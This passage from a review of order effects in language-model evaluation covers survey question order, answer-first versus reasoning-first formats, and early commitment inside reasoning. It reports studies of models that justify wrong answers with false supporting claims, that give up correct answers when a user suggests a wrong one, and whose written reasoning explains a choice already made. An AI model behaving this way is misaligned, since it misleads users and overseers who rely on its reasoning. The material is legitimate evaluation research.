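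In the fixed order, the question about short-form video came straight after questions about streaming services and YouTube, and it described short-form video as a streaming service. When Kim and Cho replaced that description with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok in a separate experiment, reported use rose from 31.6% to 76.8% of all personas. The questions about streaming may have encouraged a narrow reading of the next one, much as Smith suggested that a question about birth defects changes how people understand a later question about abortion. This is a guess, because Kim and Cho did not test the new wording in random order.

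The experiment also cannot show whether the shifts came from the earlier answers or just the earlier questions. The model received all 36 questions at once and answered them in a single reply, so it had read the last question before it answered the first. A human interviewer, by contrast, asks the questions one at a time. Each persona had its own random order, so the averages do not show which earlier question mattered.

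### What one inserted word does

To isolate the effect of an earlier answer, a tester has to change only that answer. Armstrong did this with 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They range from 0.5 billion to about 73 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Three are base models and the other 19 are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions.

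He chose 120 things to ask about, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions for each domain. For activities, the questions include whether something is a sport, whether it is dangerous and whether it is mainly a hobby. Six questions make 15 pairs, or 30 when each pair runs in both orders, so the 120 things give 3,600 ordered pairs.

In the main experiment, the model's instructions are to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey, using only Yes or No. Armstrong shows it a question and inserts Yes as its reply. He then asks another question about the same thing and reads off the probabilities the model assigns to Yes and to No. Then he repeats the conversation with No as the inserted reply. He calls the difference between the two results the coupling:

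κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two questions, a₁ is the inserted answer, and ℓ is the log-odds of a Yes. A positive coupling is an assimilation effect, and a negative one is a contrast effect.

One of his pairs asks whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. In an invented example, the model gives "mainly a hobby" a probability of 0.60 after an inserted Yes to the first question, so the log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. After an inserted No, the probability is 0.70 and the log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The coupling is 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, a contrast effect of 10 percentage points. The same coupling changes the probability of a confident answer much less. If the probability were 0.99 after the inserted No, a coupling of −0.44 would lower it only to about 0.985 after the inserted Yes.

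In Armstrong's design, the same model continues from each of two different first answers. Survey researchers cannot run this experiment on people, because respondents who give different first answers also hold different opinions.

### Towards the earlier answer or away from it

In 21 of the 22 models, changing the inserted word shifted the probability of a Yes to the next question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, regardless of direction. The median model shifted by 9 points. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the two smallest models, which shifted by 71 points and always towards the inserted word, so it came close to repeating the word inserted as its previous answer.

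Most of the other models did not stay consistent with their earlier answers. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, contrast was more common than assimilation.

| Model | Average shift in probability | Pairs with assimilation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15 points | 93% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 9 points | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 9 points | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 9 points | 44% |
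| Qwen3-4B, base | 7 points | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 17 points | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 points | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 17 points | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 points | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 12 points | 36% |

Assimilation was more common than contrast in all three base models and less common in their instruction-tuned versions. The share of assimilation fell furthest in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B. Three base models are too few to show what in the later training causes this. Larger models are not reliably less affected. The larger Llama model's answers moved less than the smaller one's, but Qwen2.5-72B's moved more than Qwen2.5-7B's.

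A contrast effect can be coherent. Someone who has just called the tomato a fruit has good reason to say that it is not a vegetable, and so does a model. But the meaning of the questions cannot explain all of the contrast. Five of the six questions about social groups are complimentary: whether most nurses, bankers or judges are honest, trustworthy, competent, respected and concerned for the public good. Pairs of these compliments make up about a sixth of all pairs in the experiment, but only 12% of all pairs showed assimilation in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Even if every pair that showed assimilation were a pair of compliments, more than a quarter of the compliment pairs would still show contrast, meaning that a Yes to one compliment made a Yes to the other less likely.

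The same model provides more direct evidence. When Armstrong told it to answer as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, still in one word, the share of pairs with assimilation rose from 12% to 81%. The questions and the inserted answers were the same, so their meaning cannot account for the reversal. The other five models he tested this way changed much less. For example, Qwen2.5-7B went from 44% to 62%, and Gemma-2-27B from 47% to 49%.

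A tiny shift counts the same as a large one in these percentages, so a model at 48% does not differ meaningfully from one at 52%. But the gap between 19% and 93% is large, so the same question order can raise one model's score and lower another's.

### A shared signal with opposite effects

Armstrong also looked for the source of the coupling inside the networks. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. For each question, he subtracted the list at an inserted No from the list at an inserted Yes. This gave a direction that represents how the answer changes the model's internal state. The more closely the directions for two questions lined up, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 across the models.

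The directions for different questions were similar enough that he could average them into one. To test whether the coupling depended on this shared direction, he removed it by replacing the state's component along it, at every token over a range of layers, with its average value in ordinary text. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. In the instruction-tuned models, removing a random direction instead left between 75% and 106%. So answers on unrelated topics, such as chess and landlords, leave much the same trace in the model's state, and nearly all of their influence on the next answer passes through it.

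The trace does not determine whether the next answer moves towards Yes or No. When Armstrong pushed the internal state a fixed distance in the Yes direction, the answers to between 0% and 21% of the questions shifted towards No in the three base models. The share was 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. This explains how one shared signal can produce assimilation in one model and contrast in another.

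It is less clear that the signal has anything to do with commitment itself. Removing it also changed the models' answers to questions asked on their own. Armstrong's gentler version of the removal left general performance nearly intact in almost every model, but three small models still reversed between 22% and 40% of their standalone answers. He concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no. The experiment therefore shows where the earlier answer has its influence, but not that these models have a special mechanism for agreeing or disagreeing with themselves. It also doesn't give testers a remedy, because removing the direction can change the answers they want to measure.

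### The QQ equality and the problem of saturation

In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Pilsung Kang tested whether a model satisfies the QQ equality, which requires the share of mixed answers (one yes and one no) to be the same in both question orders. Kang's pilot covers only Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose couplings reversed when Armstrong changed the instructions.

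A pollster can count the people who give mixed answers, but with only one model, Kang has to calculate the share from probabilities. Kang asks question A, records the probability of each answer, then inserts each answer in turn and records the probabilities for question B. Suppose the model answers yes to A with probability 0.9. After a yes to A, it answers no to B with probability 0.2, and after a no to A, it answers yes to B with probability 0.5. The share of mixed answers is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. Kang repeats the calculation with B first and compares the two shares. This method weights each inserted answer by the model's probability of producing it, whereas Armstrong's coupling treats likely and absurd answers alike.

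The pilot used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, including the poll about Clinton and Gore. Three more reused historical pairs with the names changed, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorized the published results. The last five were new. For the historical and renamed pairs, the model had to answer A or B, and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping the meanings of the two letters.

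Kang counted the equality as satisfied if the two shares differed by no more than 2 percentage points. Five pairs satisfied it and 13 violated it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that it held closely in people across 72 data sets. But the pilot's results mean very little, because the model was almost certain of nearly everything.

This is saturation, where a model gives nearly all probability to one answer. Kang called a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured, and 17 of the 18 pairs met that definition. In the extreme case, where every answer is certain, the share of mixed answers in each order can only be 0 or 1, so the difference between the orders must be −1, 0 or 1, or a half if the two letter assignments disagree. Several of the results were close to these values, including 0.98, 0.50 and 0.00. When answers are this certain,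 a test designed to compare two distributions can only show whether an answer flipped.

The flips often depended on how the letters were assigned. For Clinton and Gore, the difference between the two orders was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average, +0.18, is far from both. Of the 13 pairs that used letters, four satisfied the equality under one assignment and violated it under the other.

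Order could still affect the answers when the equality held. In one historical pair, the model always answered no to both questions when B came first. When A came first, it answered yes to both with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. Putting A first therefore raised the probability of yes on each question by 39 percentage points, but the equality held because the two answers almost always matched in either order. The 39-point increase was an average of about 68 points under one letter assignment and 9 under the other.

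Kang also told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the original survey. Seven of the eight pairs were still saturated, and two changed from satisfying the equality to violating it. But the instruction may not have been a good way to produce varied answers, because an average respondent has one most likely answer to each question, and a model that always gives that answer is arguably following the instruction.

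The saturation was probably not a fault in the measurement. For a few items, Kang sampled 200 pairs of answers in each order, and the samples agreed with the calculated probabilities. Armstrong found the same saturation on different questions. When his instruction-tuned models received a question alone, about two thirds of their answers had a probability of at least 99%. For the model Kang used, the figure was 88%. Kang suggests that the training that turns a base model into an assistant may be partly responsible. That training cannot be sufficient on its own, because Armstrong's two smallest instruction-tuned models never reached 99% on any question.

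Saturation affects the two studies differently. Log-odds can still change a lot when a probability is close to 1, so Armstrong could measure an influence that would rarely show up in the answers. A fall in log-odds from 10 to 7 is large, but the model would still say yes more than 99.9% of the time. Kang works with probabilities, where the same shift is barely visible. An evaluator who records only Yes or No will often see no order effect, and then see the answer flip on a question where the model was less sure. Checking for saturation before interpreting results is one of the design steps discussed later.

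Kang presents the work as a pilot and makes no claim about other models. Another reason for caution is that the model Kang used showed the least assimilation of the 22 in Armstrong's experiment under the survey prompt, and was the only one of six to reverse when the prompt changed.

### How far does the comparison with people go?

The basic method of survey research, comparing the same questions in different orders, also works well for models. It reveals order effects in models as it does in people, including both assimilation and contrast. The evaluation bias that White and colleagues found in people parallels Armstrong's contrast effects. But their experiments compared answering a question with only seeing it, whereas Armstrong's coupling measures the difference between a Yes and a No. The coupling therefore misses any effect that being asked has regardless of the answer. If a question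 about sport made "mainly a hobby" less likely by the same amount after either reply, the coupling would be zero.

Some explanations for order effects in people do not apply to language models. People get tired or bored during a long questionnaire, so fatigue as well as the earlier questions can affect their later answers. A model does not tire, although long conversations can cause other problems, which a later section describes. A model in a fresh context also has no memory of an earlier test, whereas a pollster who gave the same person both versions of a questionnaire a week apart would have to worry about recall.

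The model may, however, have read about the test in training. The Clinton and Gore poll appears in many papers and textbooks, so a model could reproduce the published order effect from memory. Kang tested for this with three renamed pairs. The size of the order effect changed substantially in one of them, fewer than the threshold set in advance for suspecting memorization, but three pairs are too few to rule it out.

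The largest difference is that a poll samples a population. When 57% of Americans call Clinton honest, different people have given different answers, whereas a probability of 0.57 from a model means that one system would answer differently on different runs. Human averages can also hide opposite shifts in different subgroups, and a single model has no subgroups.

Personas are meant to supply the missing population. They produce varied answers, but those answers may not vary the way people's do. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared a small model instructed to answer as a member of each group with models trained on text from online forums for those groups. The trained models came closer to the human answers on individual questions.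 Neither approach reproduced the human correlations between questions, the tendency of groups that agree with one statement to agree with another. Order effects also concern how one answer relates to another, so if these relationships are already wrong in a simulated population, an order effect in it is poor evidence of how people would react to the same questionnaire.

For evaluating the model itself, whether these effects occur in ordinary tests matters more than whether they resemble effects in people. The main weakness of the evidence on this point is that Armstrong inserted the earlier answers instead of having the models generate them. One of his questions is whether crossword solving is dangerous, and in half of the conversations that begin with it, the model appears to have answered Yes. Because the models were nearly certain of most answers, one of the two inserted answers was usually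 a reply they would almost never have given. An actual test rarely produces such a context. A generated answer might have a smaller effect, since it only confirms what the model would have said anyway, or a larger one if it comes with an explanation. Armstrong lists the effects of generated and graded answers among the questions his experiment leaves open.

Another limitation is that the largest model tested has about 73 billion parameters, and both Armstrong and Kang switched off thinking in models where it was optional. The results may therefore not apply to the many current models that think before they answer. Thinking might let a model consider each question on its merits, or give the earlier answer more opportunities to influence the result. The evidence so far is limited and mixed. Reversing two questions about games made little difference to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. But in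 the Korean study, random order moved Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers about short-form video by 27 points with thinking set to low.

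## What changes when a model must answer before it explains?

A model that writes from left to right can draw on written reasoning when it answers only if the format puts the reasoning before the answer.

### Two orders, two probabilities

Let x be the prompt, r the written reasoning and a the answer. In the answer-first format, the model draws the answer from p(a | x), the probability of each answer given only the prompt, and then draws an explanation from p(r | x, a). In the reasoning-first format, it draws the reasoning from p(r | x) and then the answer from p(a | x, r). The overall chance of an answer in the reasoning-first format is a sum over all the reasoning the model might write:

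P(a) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

If all these probabilities came from one consistent joint distribution over reasoning and answers, P(a) would equal p(a | x) and the order would make no difference. A language model need not be consistent in this way. It computes the probabilities for each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. To get p(a | x) right, it has to do all the computation in the pass that produces the answer, but for p(a | x, r) it can use results from earlier passes that are written in r.

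*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when asked for the answer alone. When it wrote out the steps, it got 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Suppose that in the answer-first format the model gives the correct answer, 9, a probability of 0.40. It would then be right in about 40 of 100 runs. In the reasoning-first format, suppose the model gets each of the two steps right with probability 0.98 and then copies the result correctly with probability 0.99. Its chance of a correct answer would be 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.95.

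Each written step also gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If a model takes ten independent steps and has a 0.98 chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right is 0.82. If a model can already answer a question reliably in one pass, reasoning first helps little and may make the answer less accurate.

### Explanations that come too late

Wei and colleagues tested whether the order of reasoning and answer matters. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, usually eight, each with its reasoning written before the answer. This raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. If the reasoning only reminded the model of relevant knowledge, its position should not matter, so they also tried examples with the reasoning after the answer. The model then did about as well as with no reasoning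 at all.

Another variation replaced the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. This didn't help either, so the benefit of reasoning first did not come just from having more tokens before the answer. The benefit was also larger on problems with more steps. For Wei and colleagues' version of LaMDA, an older Google model, writing the reasoning first raised accuracy from 73.2% to 76.2% on problems with a single operation, and from 7.6% to 44.9% on problems with several.

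Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) complicate the result in *Post-Reasoning*. They told 13 models to answer immediately and then justify the answer, and compared this with asking for the answer alone. Asking for a justification improved accuracy in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The answer cannot depend on a justification the model has not yet written, so any benefit must come from the instruction, which is part of x and can change p(a | x).

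The improvements are mostly small, however. The average relative gain is 15.57% in large part because some starting scores were very low. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, doubled its score on a set of competition problems from 1.44% to 2.88%. On GSM8K, only six of the ten open models improved, by amounts too small to conflict with the 2022 result. Still, the study shows that two testers who both require the answer first can get different scores because only one also asks for an explanation.

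### How a wrong answer produces false support

An early wrong answer can also damage the explanation that follows. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, using three sets of 500 yes/no questions that are hard to answer in one step but easy to check. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights and asked whether a series of them connected two cities.

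The prompts did not require the answer first, but GPT-4 opened with Yes or No 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time. Both models were often wrong. The table gives the error rates for the plain question and for the same question followed by "Let's think step by step".

| Questions | Correct answer | ChatGPT, plain | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
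| Prime numbers | always Yes | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | always No | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Flights | always No | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |

Whenever a model answered a plain question wrongly, it went on to justify the answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime, falsely claiming that it equals 13 × 745. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about such claims in a fresh context, for example whether 9677 is divisible by 13. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. They call this pattern hallucination snowballing, in which a model that has committed to a wrong answer supports it with claims that it would otherwise reject.

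They attribute the initial error to the limits of a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, unless some standard conjectures in complexity theory are false, a transformer (the usual design of language model) cannot solve large enough problems like the flight question in one pass. A model that opens with Yes or No is trying to do this.

The error rates need careful interpretation because every question in a set has the same correct answer. GPT-4 called three quarters of the primes composite, but a model biased toward answering No would do the same, and it would score well on composite numbers. The recognition rates have a similar weakness, since the right response to a false claim is always No. But a fixed preference for one word cannot explain all the results, because GPT-4 wrongly said Yes to 88% of the flight questions and then, in 94% of those cases, rejected the faulty step in its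 own route.

Reasoning first greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate snowballing. GPT-4 still got 58 prime and flight questions wrong, and in 55 of them it made a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked separately. A mistaken step in the reasoning stays in the context, and later steps can build on it just as an explanation builds on a wrong answer.

### Questions where reasoning first does not help

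The large effects so far come from problems with several steps. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) compared the two orders on more varied multiple-choice questions, using four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini). The differences were much smaller, and neither order was consistently better. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, reasoning first was better by 2.2 points for Claude, 5.5 for Gemini and 5.7 for Llama. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, answering first was better by 0.8 to 3.4 points for every model except Gemini. Answering first was also slightly better for three of the four models on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, although one might have expected reasoning first to help there.

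A model's accuracy can stay about the same in both orders even when many of its answers change. On a set of questions about humorous misspellings, Claude scored 88.8% whether it answered first or explained first, but its two answers agreed on only 90.2% of the questions. Across all models and benchmarks, agreement ranged from 66% to 90%. Some of this disagreement may be random, since two runs in the same order can also differ, and Xie's procedure includes each question only once in each order.

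Two of the questions show how either order can go wrong. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude answered first that it had not, and then explained that Wole Soyinka's prize belonged to him as an individual. When it reasoned first, it remembered Soyinka and answered yes, which is the answer the benchmark wants. Asked when to watch out for vampires, it answered first that vampires are not real. When it reasoned first, it worked through vampire stories and concluded that one should watch out at night. (The appendix prints the two prompts for these examples under each other's labels, but the replies match theirs.)

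*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in models that judge statements about images. In three examples, the model gave the right verdict when it answered first and the wrong one when it reasoned first, although it had perceived the image correctly both times. In one of them, it began considering whether a food was typical of a dish instead of whether it was in the picture. The examples show how a model can replace the question with a different one as it reasons, but three selected cases are not enough to tell how common this is.

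Models that drive cars or control robots provide more systematic evidence. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found that models which chose an action and then explained it did better than models which reasoned first. When they replaced a reasoning-first model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning but left the camera image unchanged, its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. So p(a | x, r) does depend on r, and bad reasoning can override good perception. The comparison of the two orders is harder to interpret because each model was trained on the order it would use, so the advantage of acting first may come partly from the training.

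How much reasoning before answering helps depends on the question. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures how often a model gives up a correct answer after a user suggests a wrong one. When the open model Tulu, after its last stage of training, reasoned before answering, this rate fell from 90% to 1% on arithmetic questions but only from 96% to 65% on knowledge questions. A model can redo a sum, but writing more does not give it a way to check an uncertain fact.

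The answer format may matter too. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to recognize the right option. It can do this in one pass more often than it can produce a number without options to choose from. This could be one reason Xie's differences are so much smaller than those on open-ended arithmetic.

### Fields in JSON and other fixed formats

Programs that use a language model often require its reply in JSON, a format with named fields such as "reasoning" and "final_answer". The model normally fills in the fields from top to bottom, so putting the answer field first creates an answer-first format, even if the developer didn't intend one. A style instruction can have the same effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) attributes the failure of a reasoning template to an instruction to lead with the conclusion. The template had worked without that instruction.

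However, studies of JSON often measure something other than the effect of answer order. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four models on 100 hard competition math problems, comparing free reasoning with a detailed JSON form. It also tested a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions. The table gives the percentage correct for the three models with complete results.

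| Model | Free reasoning | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The final answer comes last in this form, after a step-by-step solution, so field order cannot explain the losses. Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that hit the length limit. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with enough room to finish, which Fan attributes to the effort of reasoning and formatting at the same time. When the models reasoned freely before converting the solution to JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini 87%.

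One of Fan's conditions comes closer to an answer-first format. He forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call, in which a model fills in values for a program to use. The model wrote no reasoning before the call and got 10% of the problems right, compared with 60% when it reasoned freely. When the function was optional, the model mostly didn't use it and scored 57%. With the forced call, the model also had to fit any reasoning into the values, so the drop combines the effects of format and order.

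On GSM8K, which is easier, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points. Fan cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. These results make it unlikely that JSON itself is harmful, but showing that the order of its fields is harmless would require testing identical fields in both orders.

*Thinking Out of Order* runs almost the same test, using labelled sections instead of JSON. The model has to find several numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, combine them with a formula, and give the answer, the reasoning and the retrieved numbers under separate headings. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, got 91.8% right with the reasoning first and 29.4% with the answer first. For a small model without hidden thinking, the order of the fields can therefore greatly affect accuracy on problems that need calculation.

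### Models that do not write from left to right

If answering first is harmful because the model has not yet produced its reasoning, the harm should shrink in a model that can finalize its reasoning before its answer, even when the answer appears first in the text. We can test this with diffusion language models, which start with a row of blank positions, predict all of them at once, and finalize the predictions a few at a time, usually starting with the most confident.

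*Thinking Out of Order* ran its test on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, as well as on Qwen.

| Model and method | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, most confident positions first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, forced to go left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

When the answer had to come first, LLaDA lost about 12 points and Qwen lost 62, which left LLaDA well ahead. The timing fits the explanation, since LLaDA settled on its answer after about 10 of 256 steps when the formula was a simple sum, but not until about step 203 for the hardest formula. LLaDA still solved only one of the 109 hardest problems, so settling later did not make up for the ability it lacked.

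The last row of the table shows that LLaDA lost about 17 points when the researchers forced it to fix its positions from left to right. That is more than the 12 it lost without this constraint, but far less than Qwen's 62. So the freedom to delay the answer explains only a small part of LLaDA's advantage over Qwen. The rest must come from other differences between the models, such as their training or LLaDA's prediction of the whole reply at every step. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from a left-to-right one, was more sensitive to order than LLaDA on GSM8K, which suggests that training matters.

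*Answer First, Reason Later* examines the opposite case, where the answer appears last but the model may fix it early. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLaDA-8B with room for 512 tokens fixed its answer before most of the reasoning in 73.9% of replies. Restricting it to fixing positions near the first remaining blank raised its accuracy by 8.1 points.

Asking LLaDA to think step by step on GSM8K raised the share of replies in which it generated the answer before most of the reasoning from 15.9% to 24.5%, and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. With the restriction in place, accuracy was about the same with the request (83.2%) as without it (82.5%). In both cases, the finished replies would have shown reasoning followed by an answer.

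To test whether early answers cause errors, the researchers reserved a single position for the answer to a four-option question and kept it blank until about halfway through generation. As a control, they delayed a reasoning token that the model would have fixed at about the same time. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy than delaying the reasoning token, by 2.5 points for LLaDA-8B, 2.2 for a later version of LLaDA and 13.9 for Dream. This is the best evidence that the timing of the answer itself matters, but it applies to a format with a reserved answer position, which changed the models' behavior. Dream usually fixed its answers fairly late on MATH-500, but filled the reserved position almost immediately.

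The restriction made no detectable difference on two programming benchmarks, perhaps because a program has no separate answer that the model could commit to before writing the rest. It also made no difference when the model gave only a short answer, because there was no reasoning to wait for. LLaDA scored 45.7% on a sample of GSM8K questions when it gave only short answers and 77.7% when it was free to reason, so diffusion models, too, need written reasoning for these problems. Together, the two studies suggest that where the answer appears matters less than whether the model commits to it before generating the reasoning.

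### Does hidden thinking remove the effect?

If a reasoning model writes hidden thinking h before it replies, it samples its answer from p(a | x, h) even when the answer comes first in the reply. The order of the visible fields should therefore matter much less.

The evidence for this is indirect. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between two gambles, asking for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation or with a mathematical one. The order of the gambles barely affected reasoning models but strongly affected conversational models. Asking for an explanation changed the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 very little. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted much as the conversational models did, and two open reasoning models changed their choices when asked for a mathematical explanation. Ge and colleagues note that they did not separate choosing before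 explaining from explaining before choosing, so the study does not directly test field order.

Recent models still have this weakness when their thinking is turned off. Qwen3.5-27B got only 46.7% of GSM8K problems right in Sin and colleagues' answer-only condition, whereas Fan found that the older GPT-4o mini got 95% of a GSM8K sample right with written reasoning. Hidden thinking seems to protect a model by supplying the missing reasoning rather than by improving its one-pass answers. This protection could therefore fail if a model does very little thinking on a question that looks easier than it is.

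Reasoning before answering also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning determines the answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read a reasoning model's choice from its internal state before the model had written any reasoning. The next section discusses this finding.

### When answer-first is the right test

Requiring a model to answer first is the right way to test what it can do without written reasoning, though it is a poor test of the model's best performance. Knowing what a model can do without written reasoning matters to anyone who monitors it by reading its reasoning, because on those tasks there may be nothing to read. It also matters to developers who need fast, cheap answers and will have the model answer first. A reasoning-first score would overstate the performance their users will get.

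An answer-first test only works if the model answers before it reasons, and many models do not. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned thinking off in six models, or reduced it as far as possible, and examined what the models wrote before the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across the five models whose thinking could be turned off completely, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only replies to open-ended questions from almost zero to only about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

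More than half of the replies under the strict instructions therefore still contained other text, some of it reasoning. The loss might have been larger if every reply had complied. A tester could count only the compliant replies, but these may come mostly from the easier questions, which would make the model look better than it is. Lei and colleagues found compliance much easier to get when the prompt supplied candidate answers, and accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. But a multiple-choice score measures whether the model can recognize an answer, which may be much easier than producing one.

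When testers cannot turn off thinking, as with some of the newest models, a high answer-first score is not evidence that the model can do the task without reasoning.

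## Does a model that reasons first still decide first?

A model that writes its reasoning first may still have chosen its answer before it starts. In that case, the format only hides the early commitment, and the reasoning explains a choice already made. Researchers look for this by interrupting models partway through their reasoning and by reading their internal states. They often find early commitment when a model has to recall a fact or choose a tool, and much less often in arithmetic.

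### Interrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the interruption test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging about four sentences. They then cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

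Reasoning that changes answers does not necessarily improve them. On the logic test LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet AQuA was the only task where answers depended more on the reasoning.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, developed the test into a method they call forced answer completion:

1. Let the model reason to the end, and split the reasoning into sentences R₁ to Rₙ.
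2. Give the model the question again with only the first i sentences of that reasoning.
3. Add the marker that ends the thinking stage and the opening of an answer, such as the start of a JSON field, so that the model has to answer at once.
4. Record the answer as Aᵢ, and repeat for every i from 0 to n.

The answers A₀ to Aₙ form an answer trajectory, in which A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last switch, t*, is the largest i for which Aᵢ and Aᵢ₊₁ differ. If the answer never changes, t* is −1.

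In an invented example, the question is which of four numbers is prime: (A) 391, (B) 397, (C) 403 or (D) 437.

| Sentences kept | Last sentence kept | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A |
| 1 | A prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. | A |
| 2 | 437 looks prime. | D |
| 3 | But 437 is 19 × 23. | A |
| 4 | 403 is 13 × 31. | A |
| 5 | 391 is 17 × 23. | B (last switch) |
| 6 | 397 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13. | B |
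| 7 | Nor is it divisible by 17 or 19, and 23 × 23 is too large. | B |
| 8 | So the answer is B. | B |

The answer changes for the last time between A₄ and A₅, so t* is 4. If every sentence has 20 tokens, the model writes 60 of its 160 tokens after the last switch. The D in the third row is a temporary flip. Datta and colleagues smooth out such flips by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences.

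### How much reasoning follows the last switch?

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. The smoothed results differed widely across the four tasks.

| Task | Answer never changed | Switches per query | Tokens after last switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 0.02 | 856 |
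| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 0.61 | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 0.41 | 107 |
| Numeric answer | 23.5% | 1.64 | 1,193 |

The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer to about three quarters of the numeric problems. The overall figure of 32% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

The token counts seem to cover only the queries in which the answer changed. When an answer never changes, all the reasoning comes after it, so including those queries would put the share of tokens after the last switch close to 100% for tool choice, but the reported share is 57%. If so, the 856 tokens in the first row would come from about a dozen of the 1,000 queries. Smoothing also raises the average over the four tasks from 550 tokens to about 760.

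A stable answer also doesn't mean the reasoning can be skipped. Stopping Qwen3-4B before it had reasoned at all lowered its accuracy by about 15 points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 points on the numeric ones. The researchers then trained a probe to detect when the answer had settled. Stopping at that point saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

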